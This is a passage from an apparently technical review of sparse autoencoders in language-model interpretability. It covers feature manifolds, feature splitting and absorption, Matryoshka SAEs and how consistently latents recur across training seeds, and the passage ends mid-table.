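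The circular order in this experiment comes partly from the researchers. A linear map can fit seven points in five dimensions to many arrangements, including a circle with the days out of order. Two other results make a real circle more likely. First, the days appear in order in the two dimensions with the most variation, which can be found without labels. Second, a circle fitted inside the plane from the SAE clustering worked nearly as well as the original fit. In Mistral, the new answer's raw score was on average 2.0 points ahead of the old answer's with the SAE plane, compared with 2.6 with the original fit. When the team applied both fits two layers earlier, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.3, while the original fit had almost no effect.

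In the plots of these circles, the days sit at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure, but positions between the corners also have meaning. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the early version lay towards Sunday and the late version towards Tuesday. Seven discrete names can therefore have a continuous layout, and a method that reported seven units would put early and late Monday in the same one. However, the team only plotted these phrases, so this result doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the positions in between.

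### Steering from one day to another

Steering experiments do test those positions. In the earlier Wednesday and Thursday experiment, Bhalla and colleagues took activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that gave a time and a day. They marked five to ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair of neighbouring centroids, shifted the activation of a base prompt to each point, and recorded the probability of each day as the answer to "What day is it?". They did the same for temperatures, ages, years and colours, and the answers changed smoothly in each case.

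The short steps probably helped. On a circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of the straight line between two neighbours is cos(π/7), or 0.90, from the centre, so the line stays close to the circle. For two days three apart, the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested the longer moves in layer 28 of the same model. The team fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven answers and moved from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Probability passed through the intermediate days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In some straight-line experiments, unrelated words became more likely near the midpoint than any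 single answer. For days, the total deviation from the model's normal outputs was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

This comparison somewhat favours the curve, because it passes through the average activations for the intermediate days, where normal outputs are expected. The reverse experiment is less open to this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues specified a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For days, the activations they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line does, with an R² (variance explained) of 0.77 against 0.42. The model's output therefore seems to depend on the order of the days, and a description that omits this order leaves out part of how the model works.

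### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues asked what it would mean for an SAE to represent such a curve well. Let k be the number of dimensions of the flat subspace that contains the manifold. For a circle, k = 2. An SAE captures the manifold at precision ε if there is a fixed group S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ z_i(x) v_i‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold,

where the sum runs over the latents in S. The same few latents must do the job everywhere on the manifold. If an SAE assigns more latents than that, each can specialise in one region. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, and distinguish two forms of it.

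| Regime | Latents in the whole group | Latents active at one point | Overlap along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About k | All of them | The same latents everywhere |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or a few | Almost none between regions |
| Dilution | Many more than k, often about ten times as many | Several | Partial, changing gradually |

They prove that good reconstruction leads to capture under two conditions. The dictionary must contain k latents that span exactly the right subspace, and the absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1). The capture is then accurate to within a margin proportional to the reconstruction error. The proof replaces the SAE's own encoder with an idealised procedure that picks latents one at a time.

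These conditions are strict for a circle, where the limit of 1/3 means that the lines along any two directions must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. Three such lines can't fit in a plane, so the theorem stops applying once an SAE places a third latent in the circle's plane. It also excludes the earlier exact solution with four latents pointing right, up, left and down, because opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1. The idealised procedure needs only two latents because it allows negative strengths. An ordinary SAE doesn't, so it needs at least three directions to reach every side of the circle's centre, and a count somewhat above k is not a sign of failure.

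The team then built a benchmark with a known right answer. It has 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same average size. Each artificial activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per input. To score a manifold, they chose the few latents whose directions fitted it best, switched off all the others, and measured how much of the manifold's variance the chosen latents explained.

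Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, several redundant latents fired at each point. Even the best setting can't have fully captured most shapes, because four active latents leave only one for each manifold in the sum, while the eight shapes occupy 2.6 dimensions on average. A separate analysis of which latents depend on one another gave the clearest groups at 8 to 16 active latents, so the best sparsity setting depends on what the researcher measures, even on artificial data.

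### Five kinds of SAE in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of the real model. Besides TopK, they used a standard SAE that penalises the total strength of its latents, JumpReLU (which gives each latent a minimum strength for firing), BatchTopK (which limits the number of active latents over a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

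None of the five SAEs captured the manifolds compactly. The variance explained kept rising as the team allowed more latents per manifold, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. They conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime. Latents cannot have negative strengths, which could explain roughly two latents per dimension, but dilution typically involves far more.

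Measuring each manifold separately was important because a researcher who looks only at the overall score could overlook a badly distorted curve. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives an extreme example. Its SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs left 33% of the variance outside it unexplained. In Llama 3.1 8B, one direction carries 97% of the variance, but only 3% when the first position of each text is excluded.

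Years are an example of dilution. Bhalla and colleagues recorded the ten most relevant latents in each SAE as the year in the prompt changed. Each latent's strength rose and fell smoothly, and neighbouring latents overlapped. They compare this to the brain, where a population of neurons with overlapping preferences can encode a direction or a location that no single neuron encodes. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit of the year, so they fired every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

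Some of these latents are more than fragments, because they track a year's last digit or decade. Both are real properties of the year, and representing them could help a model that processes years as numerals. The years also form a helix in this model. If one turn covers about ten years, a latent for years ending in 7 picks out one side of the helix along its whole length. But these latents don't capture how close two years are. For example, 1999 and 2000 are consecutive but share neither a last digit nor a decade.

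### The shapes that each architecture can isolate

The SAE's design strongly affects where one latent stops firing and the next starts. Bhalla and colleagues' plots of the days manifold show wedge-shaped regions for TopK and straight boundaries for the standard SAE, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts. Hindupur and colleagues also tested the consequences on artificial data.

One test used clusters of points in a plane at different distances from the origin. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 for an inner cluster. F1 combines the share of the cluster on which a latent fires with the share of its firings that fall in the cluster. If a latent fires on the whole cluster and scores 0.5, only a third of its firings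 fall in the cluster. TopK did poorly on both clusters overall, although its best latent isolated the outer one quite well.

Another test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension. A single setting therefore activates either too few latents for the higher-dimensional clusters or too many for the lower-dimensional ones. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted better because they can activate different numbers of latents on different inputs.

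*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a summary of this work, says that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the shapes its design allows. The experiments support a weaker claim, because the ReLU latents did fire on the inner cluster, though they also fired on its neighbours. When a concept doesn't fit the design, the usual result may be a latent that seems to mix several concepts, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network itself mixes them.

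Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two limits. It compares each activation with a set of prototype points and gives the nearest ones strengths that add up to 1. It scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, and isolated parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. But SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes splits one concept into several.

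SpaDE did less well on Llama, explaining only about 62% of the variance. Bhalla and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why prototypes work poorly on language models. Suppose an activation is the sum of a point on the days circle and a point on the colours surface. A prototype near that activation represents one combination, such as Wednesday with red, and isn't close to either manifold alone. Prototypes therefore can't separate the days from the colours, whereas SAEs built from directions can because they add contributions together. A researcher who switches to SpaDE to get better boundaries may lose this separation.

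### Whether common curves crowd out rare features

Tiling could also affect features that have nothing to do with the curve. In Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, an SAE has N latents to divide among the features in its data. If feature i occurs in a share p_i of inputs, and L_i(n) is the loss that remains when it receives n latents, the best allocation minimises

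Σ p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ n_i = N.

If every feature is simply present or absent, each needs only one latent, so an SAE with N latents covers the N most common features. A larger SAE also covers rarer ones. With a manifold, however, each additional latent may reduce the loss a little more. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on a plain circle, the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. If the circle is common enough, these small gains can outweigh the benefit of covering a rare feature for the first time.

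The number of features that a dictionary of N latents finds depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and most of the remaining latents went to the manifold.

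Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in practice. Their best evidence against it is that when they let the artificial points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. The cones that Engels and colleagues found suggest that real features also vary in both ways.

Their other checks are less informative. If many latents crowded onto one curve, each should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, at most about a hundred latents per SAE had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. But if latents are evenly spaced around a circle, the similarity between neighbours reaches 0.97 only when there are about 26 of them. With ten latents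 it would be 0.81, and the check would miss them.

They also tried to estimate α from how often Gemma Scope latents fire. The frequencies fell with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. That inference looks mistaken, because the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. It is therefore still unknown whether β is smaller than α in real networks.

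The dilution in Llama makes the concern more plausible, since it shows that SAEs can use more latents than necessary to represent a curve. But nobody has shown that SAEs miss rarer features as a result. Researchers would need an independent list of rare features to check that.

### Recovering the curve from its latents

If an SAE reconstructs a diluted curve accurately, the strengths of the whole group of latents must still contain the curve's geometry, because the reconstruction depends on nothing else. Bhalla and colleagues found support for this when they compared different SAEs trained on the same model. Individual latents matched poorly from one SAE to another, but on a given manifold the groups produced very similar coordinates. However, the SAE does not identify which latents belong together.

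The team tried to recover the groups from patterns of firing. They reduced each latent to on or off, written s_i = 1 or −1, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i).

The terms h_i account for how often each latent fires. The couplings J_ij measure how strongly two latents depend on each other after controlling for all the others. Latents that jointly capture a manifold fire together and have positive couplings. Under shattering, the couplings are negative because a latent for one region is off when a latent for another is on. Under dilution, they are mixed in sign. Grouping latents by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign, can therefore in principle reveal a manifold in all three regimes.

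They compared this with four simpler measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given another separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, failed to separate them. This needn't contradict the earlier result, because latents near each other on a small circle point in similar directions, but latents on opposite sides of it do not.

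The method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a whole dictionary without labels. It also found a previously undescribed curve that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call the method a workaround. Many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the firing patterns, and dilution produces the least distinct groups. The nine test latents were also an easy case because the team had used labels to choose them.

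Artificial data give a rough idea of how much such regrouping recovers. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) uses 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved, with four active at a time. Individual SAE latents recovered the features with an average R² of 0.36. The better of two regrouping methods raised this to 0.65, or to 0.59 when features tended to occur together, which means the dictionary still contained much of what the individual latents missed.

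Another option is to build the grouping into the dictionary from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) proposes block-sparse featurizers, whose basic unit is a block of several directions that switch on together. A circle then needs one block with two directions. On the same artificial data, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports an R² of 0.77 for this method, whether or not features occurred together. The test was generous because the researchers matched the number of active blocks to the true number of features and made the blocks large enough for the largest manifold, and nobody knows these numbers for a language model.

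Some information is permanently lost, much of it when people keep only the latents' labels and a record of which ones fired. Goodfire shows two latents on Llama's temperature curve, one labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Without their activation strengths, these look like two separate topics, and a mild day might activate neither.

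## Feature splitting: how a dictionary's size changes its units

The number of latents an SAE uses to represent a feature, whether or not that feature is a curve, depends partly on the size of its dictionary. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a single latent from the smaller one. This feature splitting makes it hard to say which dictionary, if any, contains the units that the network itself uses.

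### One base64 latent becomes three

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described splitting in a very small, one-layer language model. One example was base64, which encodes computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for such strings, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

One of the three fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third made no sense until the team noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fired on base64 that encodes ASCII, the standard code for plain English text. The digit latent also had its own effect on the output, making the model less likely to predict a digit next. The team traced this to how the input is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally share one token, so a single-digit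 token is rarely followed by another digit. The larger dictionary had therefore found a distinction that helps the model predict text.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some "idealized set of features". A smaller dictionary would be a useful, less specific summary of that set, and finding the correct number of latents would matter less than it seemed. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of features. They also noticed that latents at one dictionary size could both split and merge at the next, so the refinement wasn't a simple tree.

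### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They mainly studied eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary twice the size of the last, from 768 to 98,304 latents.

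To test completeness they invented SAE stitching, which turns a smaller SAE into a larger one piece by piece:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the latent in the smaller SAE whose direction is most similar.
2. If their cosine similarity is below 0.7, count the larger SAE's latent as novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, count it as a reconstruction latent, and link it to every latent in the smaller SAE with a similarity above 0.7. The links join latents from the two SAEs into groups.
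4. Swap each group, removing the smaller SAE's members and inserting the larger SAE's.

The threshold came from an experiment that added latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Latents whose cosine similarity to the closest old latent was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, because they supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. Latents above 0.7 tended to increase it, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. In two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the threshold was 0.4. To count as novel, a latent therefore had to be at least 46 degrees from every old one in GPT-2 but 66 degrees in Gemma, so the cutoff for "novel" differs between models.

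Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel. One fired on "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The other novel latents showed a similar pattern on average. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so the swaps account for roughly half of its advantage. Size seems to be the main cause of the novelty, since 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 when the two SAEs were the same size.

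Stitching can reveal that a dictionary is incomplete, because a larger dictionary could only rearrange what a complete one already contained. The results also suggest that a small dictionary doesn't summarise everything, since the smaller SAE apparently had no broad latent that covered "make sure". But stitching can't show that any dictionary is complete, and the error was still falling at the last doubling, from 1.21 to 1.14.

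A novel latent also doesn't always represent a new feature. Suppose three latents cover a circle at intervals of 120 degrees. A fourth latent halfway between two of them has a similarity of 0.5 to each, so the GPT-2 rule would count it as novel, even though the first three already represented the circle.

### Taking the "Einstein" latent apart

Some reconstruction latents matched several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger SAE has fewer active latents per input but has learned nothing new about colours or shapes.

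To look for such combinations, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's dictionary. It takes the latents' directions v_i as its data instead of activations, and rebuilds each direction as a sum of a few "meta-latents". The team used 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE, with four active per direction on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

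If a latent were atomic, its direction shouldn't be a sum of a few meaningful directions that it shares with other latents. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the latents' directions. By chance, four directions picked from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of a random direction's variance in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model correctly picked that latent's own description from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

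The quiz was fairly easy because the four wrong answers came from random latents, so knowing the general topic was enough to choose Einstein over rugby. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE left unexplained may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. If so, the latent contains information that is missing from the parts the meta-SAE found.

The parts aren't obviously more basic, either. Many meta-latents closely resembled latents from an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, and replacing the meta-latents with their nearest matches from ordinary SAEs made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So the large dictionary's units are roughly combinations of a small dictionary's units. But the meta-SAE also favours sparse sums, and the team chose its size too, so a bigger one might well have a meta-latent for Einstein.

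### A latent for S that misses "short"

Feature splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A researcher can easily find both, and may prefer the pair or a single latent for the letter, depending on the purpose.

The same study found a worse kind of splitting, which the team named feature absorption. They tested Gemma 2 2B on the first letters of words, with prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T". Every word has a known first letter, so any mistake by a latent can be detected. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and looked for the latent whose reading vector was most similar to the probe.

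In layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most such words, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responded to variants of "short", fired there instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually fires, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

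Interventions confirmed that the model used this contribution. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the team removed the S direction from latent 1085, switching the latent off had no significant effect. The model still represented "starts with S" as usual, and only the SAE's description of it had a gap. Someone who looked at the inputs that most strongly activate latent 6510 would see only words starting with S and have no reason to suspect an exception.

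### Why a sparsity penalty rewards the gap

A small example based on Chanin and colleagues' proof shows why training produces such gaps. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for "short". Suppose that 5% of inputs are "short", with activation s + t, that 20% are other words starting with S, with activation s, and that the activations of the rest contain neither direction. An SAE with two latents can describe these inputs in two ways.

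| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A reads | s | s − t |
| Latent A adds | s | s |
| Latent B reads | t | t |
| Latent B adds | t | s + t |
| Strengths on other S words | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | A = 1, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 |
| Average total strength | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 |

Under absorption, latent A doesn't activate on "short" because (s − t)·(s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0. Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, but the penalty on total strength favours absorption. Partial absorption also lowers the penalty. If latent B takes over a fraction δ of the S direction, the average total strength is 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ), which falls steadily as δ rises.

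Part of this saving comes from making latent B's direction longer, which many SAEs don't allow. If every direction must have length 1, latent B needs a strength of √2 on "short", and the average is 0.27, still below 0.30. Training an SAE with a limit on the number of active latents similarly favors absorption, because absorption frees one of them for other uses. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy SAE of this kind. They also found a weaker form when the narrow feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

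In real SAEs, they counted a word as a case of absorption if the probe classified it correctly, none of the letter's own latents fired, and one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and affected the answer much more than the rest. By this measure, absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably undercounts, because it ignores cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

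### Hierarchies, combinations and finer cuts

Splitting therefore has at least three possible explanations. The network may have a real hierarchy, with both a general feature and narrower ones. The new latents may be combinations of features that the network represents separately. Or the activations may vary continuously, and a larger dictionary cuts them into smaller pieces, as in the tiling of years and temperatures.

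A meta-SAE can't distinguish between them, because all three produce latents that can be decomposed into parts. In the example above, the direction s + t is a sum, although "short" and "starts with S" form a perfect hierarchy. A "blue square" latent is a sum of blue and square. On a circle, a latent pointing diagonally is a sum of one pointing right and one pointing up. The Einstein result therefore shows that the latent's direction has parts, but not why.

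Other evidence could separate the three:

| Explanation | In the inputs | In the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Real hierarchy | The narrow property never occurs without the general one, and few inputs lie between the narrow units | Each narrow unit has an effect of its own, besides the effect they share |
| Combination | Each part also occurs without the other | Removing whatever the parts leave unexplained changes nothing |
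| Finer cut | Inputs fill the space between neighbouring units, and the borders move when the dictionary grows | Effects change gradually from one unit to the next |

The base64 latents fit a hierarchy fairly well. Letters and digits are separate characters with nothing between them, and the digit latent has its own effect on the model's predictions. But the third latent divides the same strings in a second way, by whether they encode plain text. The latents in Bricken and colleagues' other examples also have distinct effects. In a small dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing made the model more likely to predict words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger dictionary, a version for machine-learning text did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". It is less clear whether mathematical and machine-learning prose are separate groups or two regions of a continuum of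 technical writing. The different predictions don't settle this, because distant points on a continuum can also have different effects.

Einstein is harder to classify. He was always both German-born and a scientist, as in a hierarchy, but either trait can occur without the other, as with a particular colour and shape. The most useful experiment would remove the unexplained 45% of the latent's direction and test whether the model still distinguishes him from, say, Max Planck. If it did, "Einstein" would look like shorthand for several features.

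### Several dictionary sizes in one SAE

One response is to train several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n. Training then minimises the sum of the errors at every size,

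‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_n‖²,

where x̂_i may use only the first m_i latents. Early latents have to reconstruct activations without help from the later ones, so they tend to capture general features.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for latent A but not for latent B. If A does not fire on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs nothing there, and its squared error is ‖s + t‖² = 2. If A fires, the error is only ‖t‖² = 1. The gap thus adds 0.05 to the average error. It reduces average strength by at most 0.05, and training multiplies that reduction by a small weight (0.00003 in Chanin and colleagues' toy SAE), so the gap now raises the total loss.

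This protection depends on a size boundary falling between the two latents. If both belong to the smallest dictionary, the incentive for absorption is as strong as before. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed sizes and sizes drawn at random for each training batch. Random sizes would separate most pairs at least some of the time.

The Matryoshka SAE was first tested on artificial data with a known tree of features, in which a narrow feature appears only with its parent. A standard SAE absorbed parent features into the latents for their children, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost exactly. A second test used a small transformer trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

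On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard SAEs, and their latents' directions overlapped less. The Matryoshka SAEs were also better for detecting known concepts from a few latents and for erasing one concept without damaging others. On such tasks, they often improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while other designs got worse. But Matryoshka SAEs left slightly more variance unexplained and took somewhat longer to train.

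These gains matter most if the network's features form a hierarchy. Ordering the latents builds in that assumption, just as other designs build in assumptions about angles or distances. A circle has no general latent that the early positions could learn, and Bhalla and colleagues found that five designs, including Matryoshka, spread each manifold in Llama over too many latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't ensure that another training run or sparsity setting will produce the same latents.

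### Choosing a size for the task

Since no dictionary size they tried gave a canonical list, Leask and colleagues suggest trying several and keeping the one that suits the task. Their tests support this. When they used the single best latent to predict properties such as a review's sentiment, the best dictionary size varied between datasets. When they tried to remove one concept while leaving others alone, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, so a much larger dictionary might behave differently.

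Researchers can also combine latents from several SAEs of different sizes. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the stitching work, did this to build a "Frankenstein" model, which reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of latents. But it tended to have more latents active at once, which makes the comparison hard to judge.

Choosing a dictionary size by task works well when performance on the task can be scored. It helps much less when a researcher wants to know what a network represents, because the dictionary's size partly determines the answer. The researcher could still report which latents persist across sizes, and check the gaps in a general latent against a linear probe, as Chanin and colleagues did. The probe check needs labelled examples, which nobody has for most latents.

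The Anthropic team behind the 2023 conjecture has since moved away from seeking complete accounts of networks, towards safety work that should be useful sooner, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Other recent work avoids choosing a dictionary size by going back to the network's own neurons, whose number is fixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

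## The same sparse dictionary trained from different random seeds

The random seed sets the initial directions of a dictionary's latents, which training then adjusts. If latents were units of the network itself, two runs that differ only in their seeds should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that most of the latents differed.

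### Matching latents before comparing them

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. If we swap latents 5 and 900, moving each one's reading vector, offset and direction together, the SAE's output stays exactly the same, but the old and new latent 5 differ. Researchers therefore have to work out which latents correspond before comparing two SAEs.

The simplest way to match latents between two SAEs is to pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but several latents may then share one partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

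Paulo and Belrose ran the matching algorithm twice, once on the encoder's reading vectors (u_i) and once on the dictionary's directions (v_i). They counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired the same two latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They made the rule strict because a latent's u_i and v_i start out equal but can diverge during training.

### Shared and unshared latents

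The main experiment trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. Two SAEs with different seeds shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The similarities between matched latents clustered around a high value and a low one, so a typical latent had either a close counterpart or nothing much like it.

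Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would remain unmatched. The chance of recurring must therefore vary widely between latents, from high to almost zero.

Dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less when they were larger or had more active latents per input, and more when they were trained longer. Paulo and Belrose argue that feature absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch, because it also becomes more common with longer training.

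Architecture also affected how much SAEs agreed across seeds. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs that penalised the total strength of their latents agreed more than TopK SAEs did. This helps to explain why Leask and colleagues, whose SAEs were smaller and used ReLU, found a match for 94% of latents in a second GPT-2 SAE of the same size.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M had an average matched similarity of 0.80, higher than that of standard ReLU SAEs. They had tuned every architecture for consistency and used half as many latents, so agreement seems to depend on the training setup as well as the architecture. Similarity also rose with how often a latent fired, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

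Some unmatched latents were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested whether the description predicted which new texts would activate it. Accuracy averaged 72%, against 50% for guessing, and latents found in more runs tended to score higher. But one latent that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 87%, even though its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single run can therefore omit a property that another run represents clearly, though Paulo and Belrose chose such examples for their contrast, so we can't infer from them how common these latents are.

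### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

With only two runs, a latent is either matched or unmatched. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, wanted a finer measure, so they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They took one SAE as a reference and estimated each latent's reappearance probability:

p_i = (number of other runs containing a latent with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to latent i) / 95.

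The mean was about 0.75, which is also the average share of latents with a match in another run, so it is the figure to compare with the 42% for Pythia. But Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and layer. They also compared only the dictionary's directions, which makes a match easier to obtain.

They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results for several SAE designs on the same layer show that stability often comes at a price:

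| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a strength penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

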